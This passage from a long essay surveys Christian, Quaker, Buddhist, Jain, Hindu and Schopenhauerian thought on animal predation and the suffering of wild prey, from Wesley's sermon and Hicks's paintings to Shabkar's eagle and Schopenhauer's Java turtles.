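John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, expected for most of his life that the saved would end up in a restful and largely spiritual heaven. Pedlar (2013), in *His Mercy is Over All His Works*, describes how he came to expect a physical new earth with animals on it in his last decade, when animal suffering had begun to trouble him as a theological problem. The main result was *The General Deliverance*, a 1781 sermon on Romans 8:19-22. In that passage, Paul writes that creation is groaning, that it came under "vanity" through no choice of its own, and that it will be free from its "bondage of corruption". Paul does not mention animals, and readers have disagreed about whether he meant them, but Wesley says he was referring directly to them.

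Wesley's sermon begins with the contradiction between God's mercy over all his works and the misery of every kind that covers the earth. Its opening praise of God's care for animals borrows from Psalm 104, where wild asses drink from the springs and cattle eat grass, but leaves out the psalm's lions.

Wesley traces the animals' misery to Adam's rebellion. In Eden, he says, the animals were happy, immortal and kind to one another, and their perfection lay in loving obedience to humans. God's blessings reached them through Adam, so when he rebelled, the blessings stopped and everything below him suffered. The animals lost much of their understanding, and their passions turned violent. Wesley suggests that insects and worms may once have been as intelligent as the cleverest animals are now.

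He then gives examples of predation that go well beyond the lion and the wolf. The "innocent songsters of the grove" eat flies, ants and butterflies, and in the sea almost every creature eats whatever it can overpower. He guesses that perhaps a million creatures can live only by destroying others for every one that can live without doing so, though in another sermon four years later he put the share at ninety-nine in a hundred. Both figures are well above the modern estimate for animal species, but he was right that most species live by eating other creatures. He judges humans the worst of all, because the lion kills quickly and out of need, while "the human shark" torments animals by choice and may take years over it.

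Wesley believes the same animals that suffered will be freed from pain and death, "not by annihilation", which he says would be no deliverance. He therefore rejects the outcome that Aquinas had accepted. Each animal will be stronger, swifter and happier than it was in Eden, and its understanding will exceed what it had there as far as an elephant's exceeds a worm's. No creature will thirst for blood, and here he quotes Isaiah. He also wonders whether God might raise animals to know and love him as humans do. Pedlar reports that this conjecture seems to come from the Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet.

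Wesley answers the question of what use such creatures would be in heaven by asking what use they are now. If there are eight thousand species of insects, he says, nobody can name a purpose for seven thousand of them. This refutes Aquinas's argument from usefulness, at least for anyone who accepts that many insects are already useless to us.

Much of the sermon is theodicy. Wesley says he wants to answer the objection that God cannot be just if countless creatures that never sinned, and could not have sinned, suffer severely. Many working animals suffer for almost their whole lives, so any amends must come after death. But this defence is needed only if the pain of a horse or a fly is a wrong that someone must put right. Aquinas did not think it was, so he did not have to explain how God would make amends. The defence also leads Wesley to promise amends to each animal that suffered, which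 Isaiah and Irenaeus do not, because a peaceful lion in the future cannot help a lamb that a lion has already eaten.

He denied that God cares equally about a hero and a sparrow, and he used the sparrow to reassure his listeners that God must care even more about them. In practice, he urged kindness to animals within human reach, and told his preachers to see with their own eyes that their horses were rubbed, fed and bedded. He did not suggest that people should rescue the fly from the songbird, but left that to God.

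Wesley was less sure how much a lion would change. In 1781 he wrote that the animals would keep their strength and swiftness and gain more of both. His 1785 sermon *The New Creation* says the lion will have no claws to tear the lamb and no teeth to grind its bones, but does not explain how it would chew straw. Wesley adds that Isaiah's words "may be literally as well as figuratively understood", a position Irenaeus also held.

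### Hicks's paintings and the Quaker quarrel

Edward Hicks, a sign painter and Quaker preacher in Pennsylvania, painted the most famous pictures of Isaiah's animals, which have little to do with wildlife. He painted the scene repeatedly from about 1816 until he died in 1849. *The Quaker who painted what he preached* (Hoare, 2026) counts 62 versions. According to Art & Theology's *The Peaceable Kingdoms of Edward Hicks*, few earlier paintings of the subject are known, and Hicks seems to have given his to friends and family.

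Hicks took his first composition from an engraving after the English artist Richard Westall, and showed William Penn making his treaty with the Lenape people in the background. Hawkins sees this as a claim that Isaiah's peace can happen in history, at least now and then. Friends Journal's *Hicks's Peaceable Kingdom* describes how, over the years, a bank of earth appeared between the treaty and the animals and grew into a ravine, while on the near side someone offers the lion hay.

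In 1827 American Quakers split. One party followed Elias Hicks, an older cousin of the painter Edward Hicks, who trusted the light of God within each person above any outward authority. The other, the Orthodox, held to the Bible and to conventional doctrine about Christ's death. Edward sided with his cousin. The Terra Foundation for American Art's *A Peaceable Kingdom with Quakers Bearing Banners* dates the groups of Quakers in his pictures to the years after the split. One picture shows Elias in profile with the handkerchief he needed because he sweated so heavily when he preached. The foundation thinks the painting both justified the breakaway and expressed hope for reconciliation.

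According to the National Gallery of Art's *Edward Hicks*, Hicks explained his animals in an 1837 sermon that joined Isaiah's prophecy to the old medical theory of the four humours, the bodily fluids that supposedly fixed a person's temperament. He used the theory to denounce faults he saw in the Orthodox party. The wolf was the melancholy person, the leopard the sanguine, the bear the phlegmatic and the lion the choleric. Each had to give up its own will, and would then become the lamb, the kid, the cow or the ox. In this scheme, the lion and the ox are two states of one human soul. The paintings are therefore poor evidence that Hicks or his friends wanted lions to stop hunting, although many people have since enjoyed them as pictures of animals getting along.

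### Who is right about the straw

Christians still disagree about Isaiah's animals, and some of the firmest literal readers now are creationists, who believe that no animal died before Adam sinned. Collins (2024) sets out their case against several commentators in *The Interpretation of Isaiah 11:6-9*. The Puritan Matthew Poole thought the beasts represented fierce people whom the gospel makes gentle. The modern scholar John Oswalt considers that kind of reading uncontrolled because nothing in the chapter indicates what each animal stands for. But he also resists a literal reading because he thinks eating meat is fundamental to being a lion. He and Paul House read the whole scene as a single metaphor for a life without fear.

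Collins replies that if eating meat is fundamental to lions, then animals died before the Fall and creation was not good. Collins argues that God changed their bodies when Adam sinned and can change them back, and that denying this would mean redemption cannot repair all the damage it is supposed to repair.

The first half of this argument gets the history wrong, because animals were eating one another for hundreds of millions of years before there were people. The second half is better, because Oswalt and House believe in a God who will remake the world, and such a God could also change what lions eat. A lion would need a miracle to live on straw, and the prophet may well have meant to promise one.

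The better evidence for a figurative reading is literary. The chapter is about a just king, the harmony follows from knowledge, which affects people, and Jeremiah and Ezekiel both use wild beasts for human enemies. But the lion's straw is an oddly practical detail for a pure metaphor, and it matches the first diet in Genesis. Vannoy's *Major Prophets, Session 8, Isaiah 11:1-9* reports that the American scholar E. J. Young made this point by asking why a purely figurative passage would go into such detail about the animals. The poet most likely meant a reign of complete safety and imagined it with real animals, because wolves, lions and snakes were among the things that made life unsafe in ancient Judah. If so, Irenaeus was closer to the original meaning than either Maimonides or Collins, though the poem still isn't about the suffering of prey.

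Christians who expect some fulfilment also disagree about when it will come. Many of them connect Isaiah with the millennium, the thousand-year reign of Christ in the book of Revelation. Vannoy contrasts those who expect the gospel to bring this peace about gradually with those who think it must wait until Christ returns. A third group sees a partial peace now and expects full peace only on the new earth. J. Barton Payne proposed a much smaller miracle, in which animals are harmless only on Mount Zion and lions elsewhere remain carnivorous, as they always were outside Eden. This reading takes "in all my holy mountain" literally and requires no change in the rest of nature, but nearly all the world's prey would still be hunted. All of these views leave any change in animals to God, although the philosopher Jeff McMahan has since used Isaiah in an argument for considering human intervention.

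### A lion in heaven

Theologians who accept evolution cannot blame Adam for predation. *Animal Pain and the Evidential Problem of Natural Evil* describes a common response, which it associates with John Polkinghorne, Arthur Peacocke and Holmes Rolston. On this view, pain and death are part of an orderly world that produces living things by natural processes. Rolston adds that advanced sentient life arises only in species higher up the food chain. The work objects that each creature then suffers alone for a greater good it can't understand, and that God looks indifferent to that suffering.

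The British theologian Christopher Southgate tried to meet that objection in *The Groaning of Creation* (2008). He argues that evolution, with all its suffering, was probably the only way God could bring about creatures of such beauty and variety. But he does not think the result justifies what happens to the losers. His example is the white pelican, which usually lays two eggs, the second as insurance. If the first chick thrives, it generally pushes the second out of the nest to starve. Southgate holds that God suffers with such creatures, and that those whose lives were cut short will have some fulfilment after death. This is close to Wesley's view, except that Southgate does not believe in an original Eden.

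A fulfilled lion is much harder to imagine than a fulfilled pelican chick, which only needs to be fed and to fly. If hunting made lions what they are, a heaven without it seems to leave out most of what a lion does well, and Southgate admits that a predator that neither hurts nor destroys is hard to picture. He considers one possibility from "The Heaven of Animals", a poem by the American writer James Dickey, in which the hunters have claws and teeth grown perfect and still leap on their prey. The prey feel no fear, and after they fall they get up and walk again. This lets lions remain hunters but gives up Isaiah's promise that nothing on the holy mountain will hurt or destroy. C. S. Lewis had taken the opposite approach in *The Problem of Pain* (1940), suggesting that a harmless lion would still be awe-inspiring and that its present fangs and claws are a poor imitation of whatever it will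 have instead, though he did not say what that would be.

Southgate's account also raises the question of why God did not begin with heaven, if creatures can flourish there without killing. He answers that heaven may be able to preserve such creatures but could not have produced them. A lion in heaven would no longer hunt, but it would owe its shoulders and eyesight to millions of years of hunting by its ancestors, and the gazelle beside it would owe its speed to the same hunts.

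## Compassion for all beings in Buddhist, Jain and Hindu texts

Buddhists, Jains and Hindus have traditionally believed that every creature has lived before and will be reborn. Its next life could be as a human, a god, an animal or a being in hell, depending on its karma, the moral effect of its past actions. A lion may once have been a person, and the gazelle it eats may once have been its mother. Anyone who believes this has a personal reason to care about what animals do to one another. But the same belief also explains why animals suffer, and it suggests that a kinder life in the wild would not help them for long.

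### Why birth as an animal is a misfortune

Finnigan (2017), in *Buddhism and animal ethics*, describes the six realms of traditional Buddhist cosmology: two for gods and one each for humans, animals, hungry ghosts and the inhabitants of hell. Early Buddhists thought that animals were conscious and could suffer, so the rule against killing or harming others covered them. But they ranked animals below humans and saw rebirth as an animal as a sign of moral deficiency. A monk who killed a person had to leave the order, while one who killed an animal only had to confess in public.

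In the Balapandita Sutta, a discourse in the early collection called the Majjhima Nikaya, the Buddha tells his monks that a fool, meaning someone who thinks, speaks and acts badly, may be reborn as an animal. In Horner's translation, *Discourse on Fools and the Wise* (1954), he divides the animals into grass-eaters such as horses and deer, dung-eaters such as pigs and jackals, and those that live and die in darkness, in water or in filth. He has no separate class for hunters, and he treats rebirth as an animal as a misfortune even for one that is never preyed on.

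The Buddha mentions predation when he explains why it is so hard to become human again. He asks the monks to imagine a yoke with one hole drifting on the sea, and a blind turtle that surfaces once in a hundred years. The turtle will put its neck through the hole sooner than a fool who has fallen into the low realms will regain a human birth, because nobody there does good and there is "devouring of one another there and feeding on the weak". Predation thus helps keep animals in the low realms. Killing is bad karma, so a tiger seems to harm its own future every time it kills to eat, and a Buddhist has reason to pity it as well as the deer it kills.

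In a discourse excerpted on Reading Faithfully, a site of daily readings, the Buddha says that a merciless killer will go to hell or become a creeping animal, such as a snake, scorpion, cat, mouse or owl. The list includes both predators and prey, so a cruel person may be reborn as either. Another excerpt on the site compares rebirth as an animal to falling into a sewer. The scholar Reiko Ohnuma, quoted in Lion's Roar's *What the Animals Taught*, describes animal life in Indian Buddhist thought as "a miserable and pathetic existence" that ends in terror.

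A Sanskrit work on meditation from the third century AD gives more attention to the prey. In *Becoming Animal*, Stuart (2019) translates a passage in which a monk pictures sea creatures all intent on eating one another, the large overpowering the small. Birds fear other animals as well as hunger, cold and human traps. A few frightened animals stop trembling long enough to feel faith in the Buddha, and this brings them closer to being free. A later passage compares the mind to a painter who colors each realm of rebirth. The animals, who drink one another's blood, are yellow with desire, aversion and delusion. Isaiah's list of prey includes only livestock and children, whereas here the fear felt by wild animals is one of the standard miseries of the world. The nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer drew on Indian thought when he wrote about the same subject.

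### Shantideva's wish for the animals

Shantideva, an eighth-century Indian monk, wrote the *Bodhicaryavatara*, a long poem on how to become a bodhisattva. A bodhisattva seeks awakening in order to free all other beings from suffering, and keeps being reborn to do so. In the tenth and last chapter, Shantideva gives away whatever merit he has earned by writing the poem and wishes, among other things, that it will free animals from the fear of being eaten by one another.

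Shantideva's wish for animals takes up half a verse, and the other half asks that the hungry ghosts be as happy as the people of Uttarakuru, a mythical country in the north. But the wish for animals is more clearly for the benefit of the prey than any earlier wish discussed here. Shantideva wants to end the animals' own fear, and his wish neither benefits shepherds nor gives credit to a king.

Shantideva does not say how predation is to end. The tigers might lose their appetite for meat, or disappear, or all the animals might be reborn as something else. Most of the wishes around this verse are also for miracles, such as lotuses raining down on the hells, the blind seeing, and women giving birth without pain. *Buddhism and Utilitarianism* (Baker 2023) quotes a line in which he even hopes that the word "death" will perish. Buddhists who recite such wishes are also training their own minds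 in compassion, and the verse could serve that purpose even if tigers never changed their behavior.

Two earlier passages in the poem support opposite answers to whether one should do anything more. In the fifth chapter, Shantideva asks where he could take fish and other creatures to keep them safe from killing. He evidently finds no such place, and concludes that moral perfection lies in the resolve not to kill. Likewise, he says that nobody has enough leather to cover the earth, but that the leather of a pair of shoes does just as well. This is advice to change oneself and leave the world as it is. In the eighth chapter, however, he argues that there is no lasting self, and so no reason to treat one's own pain as more important than anyone else's. If any suffering must be prevented, he says, then all of it must be. This argument covers the pain of a deer in a tiger's jaws, whatever the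 practical difficulties of preventing it.

### Feeding the tigress and the hawk

The poet Aryashura's *Jatakamala*, a collection of stories about the Buddha's earlier lives, probably dates from the fourth century. In the first story, the future Buddha is a hermit walking in the hills with a disciple. He sees a tigress below him, so weak with hunger after giving birth that she is about to eat her cubs. He sends the disciple to look for food, then asks himself why he should look for meat from another body when he has his own. He throws himself off the cliff, and the tigress eats him.

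The hermit keeps the tigress from eating her cubs, which saves them and spares her from committing a terrible act. He doesn't try to change her nature. She will need to eat again within days, and the cubs will grow up to hunt. The story leaves out the deer they will eat. The hermit's compassion is for the animals in front of him, which here are mostly predators.

Baker (2021), in *Buddhism and effective altruism*, thinks that the tigress gains little in the long run. Not eating her cubs may spare her hell in her next life, but she will end up there eventually, like every creature that keeps being reborn without awakening. He suggests that such acts of self-sacrifice matter chiefly as training, since people who want to become bodhisattvas have to develop compassion before they can teach. After his awakening, the Buddha spent decades teaching rather than feeding himself to another animal.

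Hindus and Buddhists tell similar stories about a king, a dove and a hawk, in which the predator argues its case. In one version in the *Mahabharata*, the Sanskrit epic, the dove flies to King Ushinara for protection. The hawk objects that the dove is its natural food, and that the king is saving one life but ending several, because the hawk, its mate and its young will die without it. The king offers it an ox, a boar, a deer or a buffalo instead. The hawk refuses, and will accept only the dove's weight in the king's own flesh. But the dove grows heavier with each piece he cuts off, until he climbs onto the scales himself. The two birds then reveal that they are gods who came to test him.

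The king's first offer would kill a deer instead of a dove, which is no improvement unless doves matter more than deer. His second offer harms only himself, and he consents to it. The story works as a test of generosity, but not as a general solution to predation, because one king's body cannot feed every hawk.

### The birds of the Pure Land

Many Buddhists in East Asia hope to be reborn in the Pure Land, a world in the far west that belongs to the Buddha Amitabha. According to the longer of the two main sutras about it, he vowed before his awakening that his land would have no hells, hungry ghosts or animals. Its people do not need to kill for food, because meals appear before them when they wish, and the sight and smell are enough to satisfy them.

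The shorter sutra nonetheless describes many birds in the Pure Land. In the usual Chinese version, cranes, peacocks and parrots sing six times a day and remind everyone who hears them of the Buddha's teaching. The Buddha tells his disciple Shariputra not to suppose that the birds were born there because of bad karma, since the Pure Land has no animal realm, or even the name of one. Amitabha made the birds himself to spread his teaching.

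Whoever composed this passage had noticed that birds in paradise would contradict the vow, but wanted them anyway, because a garden without birdsong must have seemed incomplete. Amitabha's birds sing without any of the suffering of a bird's life, but they are there for the benefit of the human listeners.

The Pure Land is an example of emptying because it has no animals, but rebirth makes their absence much less harsh than it would be if each animal lived only once. Buddhists could see it as a promotion for the animals, because a being that is now a sparrow may later reach the Pure Land in a better form. In some of the earliest Chinese versions of the longer sutra, Amitabha's invitation explicitly includes flying and crawling insects. People go to the Pure Land one at a time, after they die, and the sutras do not suggest that anyone should empty this world of its animals.

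### Natural enemies near a saint

In the *Yoga Sutra*, a short Sanskrit guide to yoga from about AD 400, Patanjali lists the powers that come from each of several virtues. The first is ahimsa, not harming any living being. He writes in verse 2.35 that when a person is firmly established in it, all enmity ceases in that person's presence. In the oldest commentary, this applies to every living creature. Vachaspati Mishra, a commentator of about the tenth century, writes that natural enemies such as the horse and the buffalo, the mouse and the cat, and the snake and the mongoose make peace because they take on the saint's state of mind.

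Patanjali's verse is mainly about hostility, since horses and buffaloes do not eat each other. A cat, however, can eat a mouse without hating it, and neither Patanjali nor Vachaspati says what the cat eats while it stays near the saint. The peace also extends only a short distance from the saint. A cat that wandered off would presumably become dangerous again, and if there were only a few saints, most places would not be peaceful. Sanskrit poets often described forest hermitages in this way, with tame deer and gentle beasts of prey, to show how holy the hermits were.

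Natural enemies at peace are a favorite subject of Jain art. Jains revere twenty-four teachers called Jinas, or conquerors. The last, Mahavira, lived at about the same time as the Buddha. When a Jina becomes all-knowing, the gods build a great assembly hall with three walls, and gods, humans and animals come to hear him. The animals sit inside the second wall, natural enemies side by side, and each listener understands the sermon in its own language. Paintings of the scene often include pairs such as a snake and a peacock. Another popular picture shows a lioness and a cow drinking from the same trough, while the calf suckles from the lioness and the cub from the cow.

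These animals are listening to a sermon, and Jains believe that some animals can understand one well enough to act on it. In a ninth-century account by the monk Gunabhadra, Mahavira was a lion in an earlier life. Two monks found him hunting deer and told him about his past births and what lay ahead. The lion wept, gave up killing, and fasted until he died. He was reborn as a god, and eventually as Mahavira.

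Gunabhadra's lion is the only converted predator discussed so far whose diet is at all realistic. Isaiah's lion switches to straw, which would need a new body, while Gunabhadra's keeps his body and starves. Jains admire fasting to death as a way for a religious person to end life, so they see the lion's death as a triumph, and he does far better in his next birth. If there were no next birth, he would just have died because he couldn't live without meat.

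### Whether people should stop a predator

None of these wishes, stories and images is an instruction to ordinary people to stop predation. The practical rules in the same traditions are mostly about how humans treat animals. Finnigan notes that the Buddha encouraged his followers to rescue animals and set them free, but the animals in the discourse she cites are livestock that a brahmin was about to sacrifice. The emperor Ashoka, who ruled most of India in the third century BC and supported Buddhism, came a little closer to a rule against predation. One of his edicts, carved on pillars around the empire, forbids feeding one living creature to another. This would have affected anyone who kept a hunting animal, but it could not stop wild animals from hunting.

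Finnigan reconstructs five Buddhist arguments for not harming animals, some of which extend to wild predators more easily than others. The simplest is that suffering is bad in itself and should be prevented. Another is Shantideva's, that if there are no selves then nobody's suffering deserves special treatment. If either is right, it should make no difference whether a human or a tiger causes the pain. The argument from karma gives people a reason not to harm animals, because butchers will suffer as their animals did, but no reason to interfere with a tiger. The Buddha's appeal to fellow feeling, that other creatures dislike being killed just as I do, is also addressed to someone deciding whether to kill. The last argument is that a compassionate person does not harm animals, and it extends to predators only if compassion also requires rescuing their prey.

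Buddhists could also object to the two arguments that apply to the tiger. Finnigan points out that followers of Madhyamaka, an influential school of Buddhist philosophy, deny that anything has an intrinsic nature, so they may not accept that suffering is intrinsically bad. The argument from no-self may go too far, because it could remove the ordinary distinction between one person and another as well as selfishness. Finnigan tests the arguments on whether Buddhists should eat meat, where it is clearer than in the tiger's case who would have to change.

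The Tibetan Buddhist yogi Shabkar (1781–1851) fought a predator to protect its prey. He was staying by a lake where, every day in spring, an eagle caught three or four young waterfowl and tore out their hearts while they were alive. *Animal Ethics are Environmental Ethics in Tibetan Buddhism* (Simonds, 2024) quotes his account of defending them with a slingshot. Once, when the eagle fell into the water and began to sink, he pulled it out, waited for it to dry, hung the slingshot around its neck and scolded it. Later he hit it with a stone and nearly killed it. He says he saved several thousand birds in two years, but the season lasted only two months, so by his own figures the eagle would have taken fewer than 500. Even so, he went to a great deal of trouble for wild animals that were of no use to him.

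The scholar Daniel Capper takes the story as evidence that Buddhist compassion cannot support an environmental ethic. Shabkar felt sorry for the baby birds, he says, but had little compassion for the eagle or for whatever the birds themselves ate, and did not understand the system they were all part of. Simonds replies that Buddhists have a reason to care about rivers and forests even if only conscious beings matter in themselves. Everything depends on other things, so a polluted river means suffering for the fish and birds that live there. He also thinks the scolding was a kind of compassion, because Shabkar was trying to teach the eagle and probably did not know that it could live only on meat.

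Simonds gives no general rule on predation. He would apply, case by case, the Buddhist doctrine of skilful means, which allows a bodhisattva to do something normally forbidden if it will relieve suffering. If the waterfowl were so numerous that they endangered the lake, a modern Shabkar might leave the eagle alone, or might have his monastery catch and neuter the birds. Or he might follow the American philosopher Jeff McMahan and phase out the predator, perhaps by limiting its breeding and feeding the survivors meat substitutes, provided that this reduced suffering overall and did not upset the ecosystem too much. Simonds seems content to let the same principles lead to any of these, which makes his account hard to refute. It also means that Tibetan Buddhism, as he presents it, neither requires nor rules out an end to predation, and the answer depends on the facts about the particular lake.

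### Karma and the cat's dinner

Some Jains have argued that people should not interfere with predation at all. Acharya Bhikshu, who founded the Terapanth order in western India in 1760, taught that rescuing a mouse from a cat is at best a worldly kindness, with no religious merit. The rescuer uses force, leaves the cat hungry, and does not make it any less willing to kill. Bhikshu thought true compassion meant persuading a killer to give up killing, which might work on a butcher but not on a cat. Other Jains found this heartless, and many of them support shelters for old and injured animals. The Jain bird hospital in Old Delhi, however, treats hawks only as outpatients, because it does not serve meat and hawks eat the kinds of birds it houses.

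Bhikshu's argument has some force against Shabkar, because the eagle he scolded stayed away for some time but then came back to hunt. That does not make the rescue pointless, since the fledgling he picked up unconscious from a boulder recovered and ran back into the water. Whether the rescue was good for the bird does not depend on whether it counts as a religious achievement.

The doctrine of karma gives a different reason for accepting predation, that the victims have earned it. For Hindus who believe in a good God, this is also a theodicy. Shankara, the eighth-century Vedanta philosopher, considers the objection that God must be unfair and cruel because he makes the gods extremely happy and animals extremely miserable. He replies that God gives each creature the life it has earned through its past actions, much as rain falls on every field but rice grows from one seed and barley from another.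 In his view, there was no first life in which God could have treated creatures unfairly. Gupta and Barua (2022) discuss Vedantic views of animal suffering in *The alchemy of suffering in the laboratory of the world*, at a time when philosophers of religion generally are giving the subject more attention.

Shankara can therefore explain the death of a fawn without appealing to Adam's sin, which Wesley could not do. But the explanation depends entirely on rebirth, and the fawn has no memory of whatever it did in a past life. It also doesn't follow that people should leave the fawn to die. If people were obliged not to interfere with the results of bad karma, they could not feed the hungry or treat the sick, which Buddhists, Jains and Hindus all regard as good deeds. At most, karma shows that predation is not unjust, but the prey still feels pain, and compassion is a response to pain.

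### Leaving the cycle, with and without rebirth

The most serious Buddhist reason for not trying to end predation is that doing so would leave animals in samsara, the cycle of rebirth. Baker calls this samsaric futility. Buddhists hold that life in the cycle is pervaded by *duhkha*, which means suffering and every kind of dissatisfaction, and that its ultimate cause is delusion. Any help that does not bring a being closer to awakening is therefore ineffective in the long run. Saving someone from malaria would improve one life, but the person would then die of something else and be reborn. An earthly utopia would not free its inhabitants, who would sooner or later be reborn elsewhere, and extinction would not free anyone either.

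On this view, a forest without predators would be a better place to be reborn as a deer, but nothing more. The deer would still be an animal and still very unlikely to become human. Baker regards teaching as the most valuable help, but a deer can hardly receive it. He also reports a traditional warning that unawakened people who try to help others may do harm unintentionally, and he thinks Buddhists would worry most about plans that depend on long chains of reasoning. Redesigning the food chain would certainly require such a plan.

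The futility of worldly help is a weak reason to ignore prey in particular, because it applies equally to helping a hungry child. Baker accepts that such help does good while it lasts, and that giving it is part of a future bodhisattva's path. A Buddhist who would rescue a child from a river, knowing that the child will still die and be reborn, needs another reason to leave a fledgling to an eagle.

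Many Buddhists today doubt that rebirth happens. Dropping the belief removes the charge of futility, but also the explanation from karma and any hope that the prey will have a better next life. A gazelle then has one life, which may be short and end badly. Death also becomes a complete escape from suffering. If the absence of *duhkha* is all that matters, the best thing anyone could do would then be to destroy all conscious life at once. Almost everybody finds this conclusion appalling, and Baker regards it as a decisive reason to reject any view that implies it.

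He does not think Buddhists are committed to such a view. On his reading, they value the conscious experience of being free from *duhkha*, so an empty world would be neither good nor bad, while a world of awakened beings would be good. Baker (2024), in *Is Buddhism without rebirth 'nihilism with a happy face'?*, adds that even unawakened lives can contain more good than bad. His example is a walk beside a lake when the sun breaks through the clouds. The pleasure will not last, and part of the walker may want more, but the experience is still worth having.

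This is convincing for people, but less so for wild animals. Baker mentions the traditional view that beings in the animal realm suffer so much that they have little chance of progressing towards awakening. Without rebirth, they will never get a better life. A Buddhist could still say that a gazelle also has good days by the lake, but whether those outweigh its suffering is the same uncertain question that Browning and Veit raised about wild lives in general. Someone who thought they did not, and who no longer believed in rebirth, would struggle to explain why it would be bad for wild animals to die out.

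In *Buddhism and the Ethics of Species Conservation*, James argues that a species cannot be a proper object of compassion because it is an abstract thing and cannot suffer. In a PhilPeople summary of a 2024 paper on Buddhist animal ethics, Baker names three common beliefs about animals that he thinks Buddhism puts in doubt. One is that extinction is tragic. Another is that animal welfare deserves some attention but need not be the top priority, which he says traditional Buddhism challenges.

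The third is that every conscious animal matters morally. The difficulty is that Buddhists distinguish pain from the aversion people usually feel towards it, and hold that only the aversion makes pain bad. Baker is confident that cows, chickens, pigs and fish feel this aversion, but he thinks a few species may have minds too simple for it. If caterpillars are among them, a Buddhist who follows this reasoning would have no reason to worry about what parasitic wasps do to them, although earlier Buddhists listed even maggots among the beings that suffer in the animal realm.

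Buddhists might find it easier than Christians to accept a lion that no longer hunts. John Oswalt thought eating meat was fundamental to being a lion, but most Buddhists deny that anything has a fixed essence. Baker thinks they should therefore have no objection in principle to altering human biology to reduce suffering, as long as it did no harm. He does not extend the point to lions, but David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to end suffering throughout the animal kingdom, appeals to the Buddha in support of his program.

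## Schopenhauer on the animal that eats and the animal that is eaten

Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860) admired the ancient scriptures of India above almost anything written in Europe, and he agreed with the Buddhists that suffering pervades life. But he accepted rebirth only as a myth, and he did not believe in a God who would one day end predation. He thought predation showed the world's true nature more plainly than anything else.

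### A will that feeds on itself

In 1818 Schopenhauer finished the first volume of his main work, which an older English translation calls *The World As Will And Idea* (1909). He starts from Immanuel Kant's view that people know things only as they appear to the mind, in space and time, and never as they are in themselves. Schopenhauer thought there was a way round this limit, because people know their own bodies both from outside, as objects, and from inside, as wanting and striving. He concluded that everything else has the same inner nature, which he called will. It has no final goal and is mostly mindless. A falling stone, a growing plant and a hunting dog all express it, at rising levels of complexity.

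Schopenhauer holds that there is only one will, which space and time make look like many separate things, much as a magic lantern shows many pictures with a single light. These things fight over the same matter. The fight is clearest among animals, since each can live only by destroying something else, and so the will to live "everywhere preys upon itself". His examples include the ichneumon wasp, a parasitoid, and an Australian ant that fights itself when cut in two, the head biting the tail and the tail stinging the head. In section 28 he explains that the will has to live on itself because nothing else exists and "it is a hungry will".

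On this theory, a change of diet would not end the conflict. Grass is also will, and Schopenhauer counts digestion, colliding crystals and the pull between a planet and its sun as cases of the same struggle. In this sense, Isaiah's lion would still be feeding on itself when it ate straw. But straw and crystals feel nothing, so a lion that ate straw would spare the lamb a painful death. Predation is terrible because of the pain, and the theory of a universal conflict does not by itself distinguish killing a lamb from damaging a crystal.

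Schopenhauer also thought that animals have minds because, unlike plants, they must search for their food. He accepted, as Paley did, that animals are remarkably well suited to their surroundings and their prey. But he said that this harmony goes only far enough to keep each species in existence, and leaves individuals at war with one another.

### The turtles of Java

In 1844 Schopenhauer added a second volume to *The World as Will and Representation*, which he later enlarged. Its twenty-eighth chapter, *Characterization of the Will to Life* (2018) in a modern translation, opens with an attack on philosophers who say that the world is God. He tells them to look at the world's creatures, which survive for a while only by eating one another. He says a god who chose to turn into such a world must have been "plagued by the devil".

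Later in the chapter Schopenhauer retells a report by Franz Junghuhn, a German naturalist who explored Java. Junghuhn came to a plain covered with skeletons as far as he could see, and took it for a battlefield. The bones belonged to turtles five feet long, which had come out of the sea to lay their eggs. Packs of wild dogs turn the turtles on their backs, tear off the shell that covers the belly and eat them alive. Often a tiger then pounces on the dogs. This happens thousands of times, year after year, and Schopenhauer asks whose guilt the turtles are suffering for.

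Shankara would have answered that the turtles were suffering for what they had done in past lives, and Wesley would have blamed Adam. Schopenhauer says only that this is how the will to live shows itself. He valued the doctrine of rebirth as a myth that taught ordinary people the truth that killer and victim are fundamentally one being. In the myth, the killer is reborn as the same kind of animal as its victim and dies the same death. This rebirth is unnecessary in Schopenhauer's own theory, because the dog and the turtle are already the same will. That unity does little to help the turtle, which still suffers the pain of being eaten and gets none of the benefit.

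The passage is nonetheless strong evidence of concern for wild prey. Nobody owned the turtles, and Schopenhauer describes no benefit to people if the dogs went away. The turtles die while producing young that the dogs will also hunt. He uses them, along with the mole that digs in darkness all its life for a few grubs, to argue that an animal's effort and suffering outweigh what it gains from living.

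### One moment and a whole life

His best-known remark on predation comes from *Additional remarks on the doctrine of the suffering of the world* (2015), an essay in *Parerga and Paralipomena*, which he published in 1851. He suggests that anyone who thinks the world contains at least as much pleasure as pain can quickly test this by comparing the feelings of an animal that is eating another with those of the animal being eaten. Jeff McMahan cites Schopenhauer in the modern debate about predation.

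Hardly anyone would say that the meal feels as good as the death feels bad. But the test compares how strong two feelings are at one moment, while the claim being tested is about all the pleasure and pain in the world. That total also depends on how long each feeling lasts, how often it occurs and what else happens in the two animals' lives.

Pain can outweigh pleasure when one animal eats another, as Schopenhauer says, without outweighing it over the prey's whole life. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fox enjoys eating a rabbit at 10 points a minute for ten minutes, and the rabbit suffers at 200 points a minute for the five minutes it takes to die. The pain is twenty times as strong as the pleasure, and the totals are 1,000 points of pain and 100 of pleasure. But if the rabbit had lived for 400 days, each with 5 points more pleasure than pain, it had gained 2,000 points before it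 met the fox. Its whole life, including its death, then contains 1,000 points more pleasure than pain.

The result can easily go the other way. A rabbit that dies the same way after 20 days gains only 100 points and ends 900 behind. If four rabbits in a litter of five die that young and the fifth lives for 400 days, the litter ends 2,600 points behind. The answer therefore depends heavily on how many animals die young. Schopenhauer's test gives no information about that number, but later writers on whether suffering predominates in nature have had to consider it.

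The test also leaves out what happens to the fox if it fails to catch the rabbit. If it starves over ten days at 300 points a day, it loses 3,000 points, three times what the rabbit lost. This does not by itself justify the kill, because one rabbit does not keep a fox alive for long. If the fox needs a hundred rabbits over its life, the losses from their deaths total 100,000 points. But the rabbits would have died eventually anyway, and if they had starved like the fox, their deaths would have been worse. To measure the harm of predation, one would have to compare each rabbit's life with the life and death it would have had without foxes.

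### Whether pleasure can make up for pain

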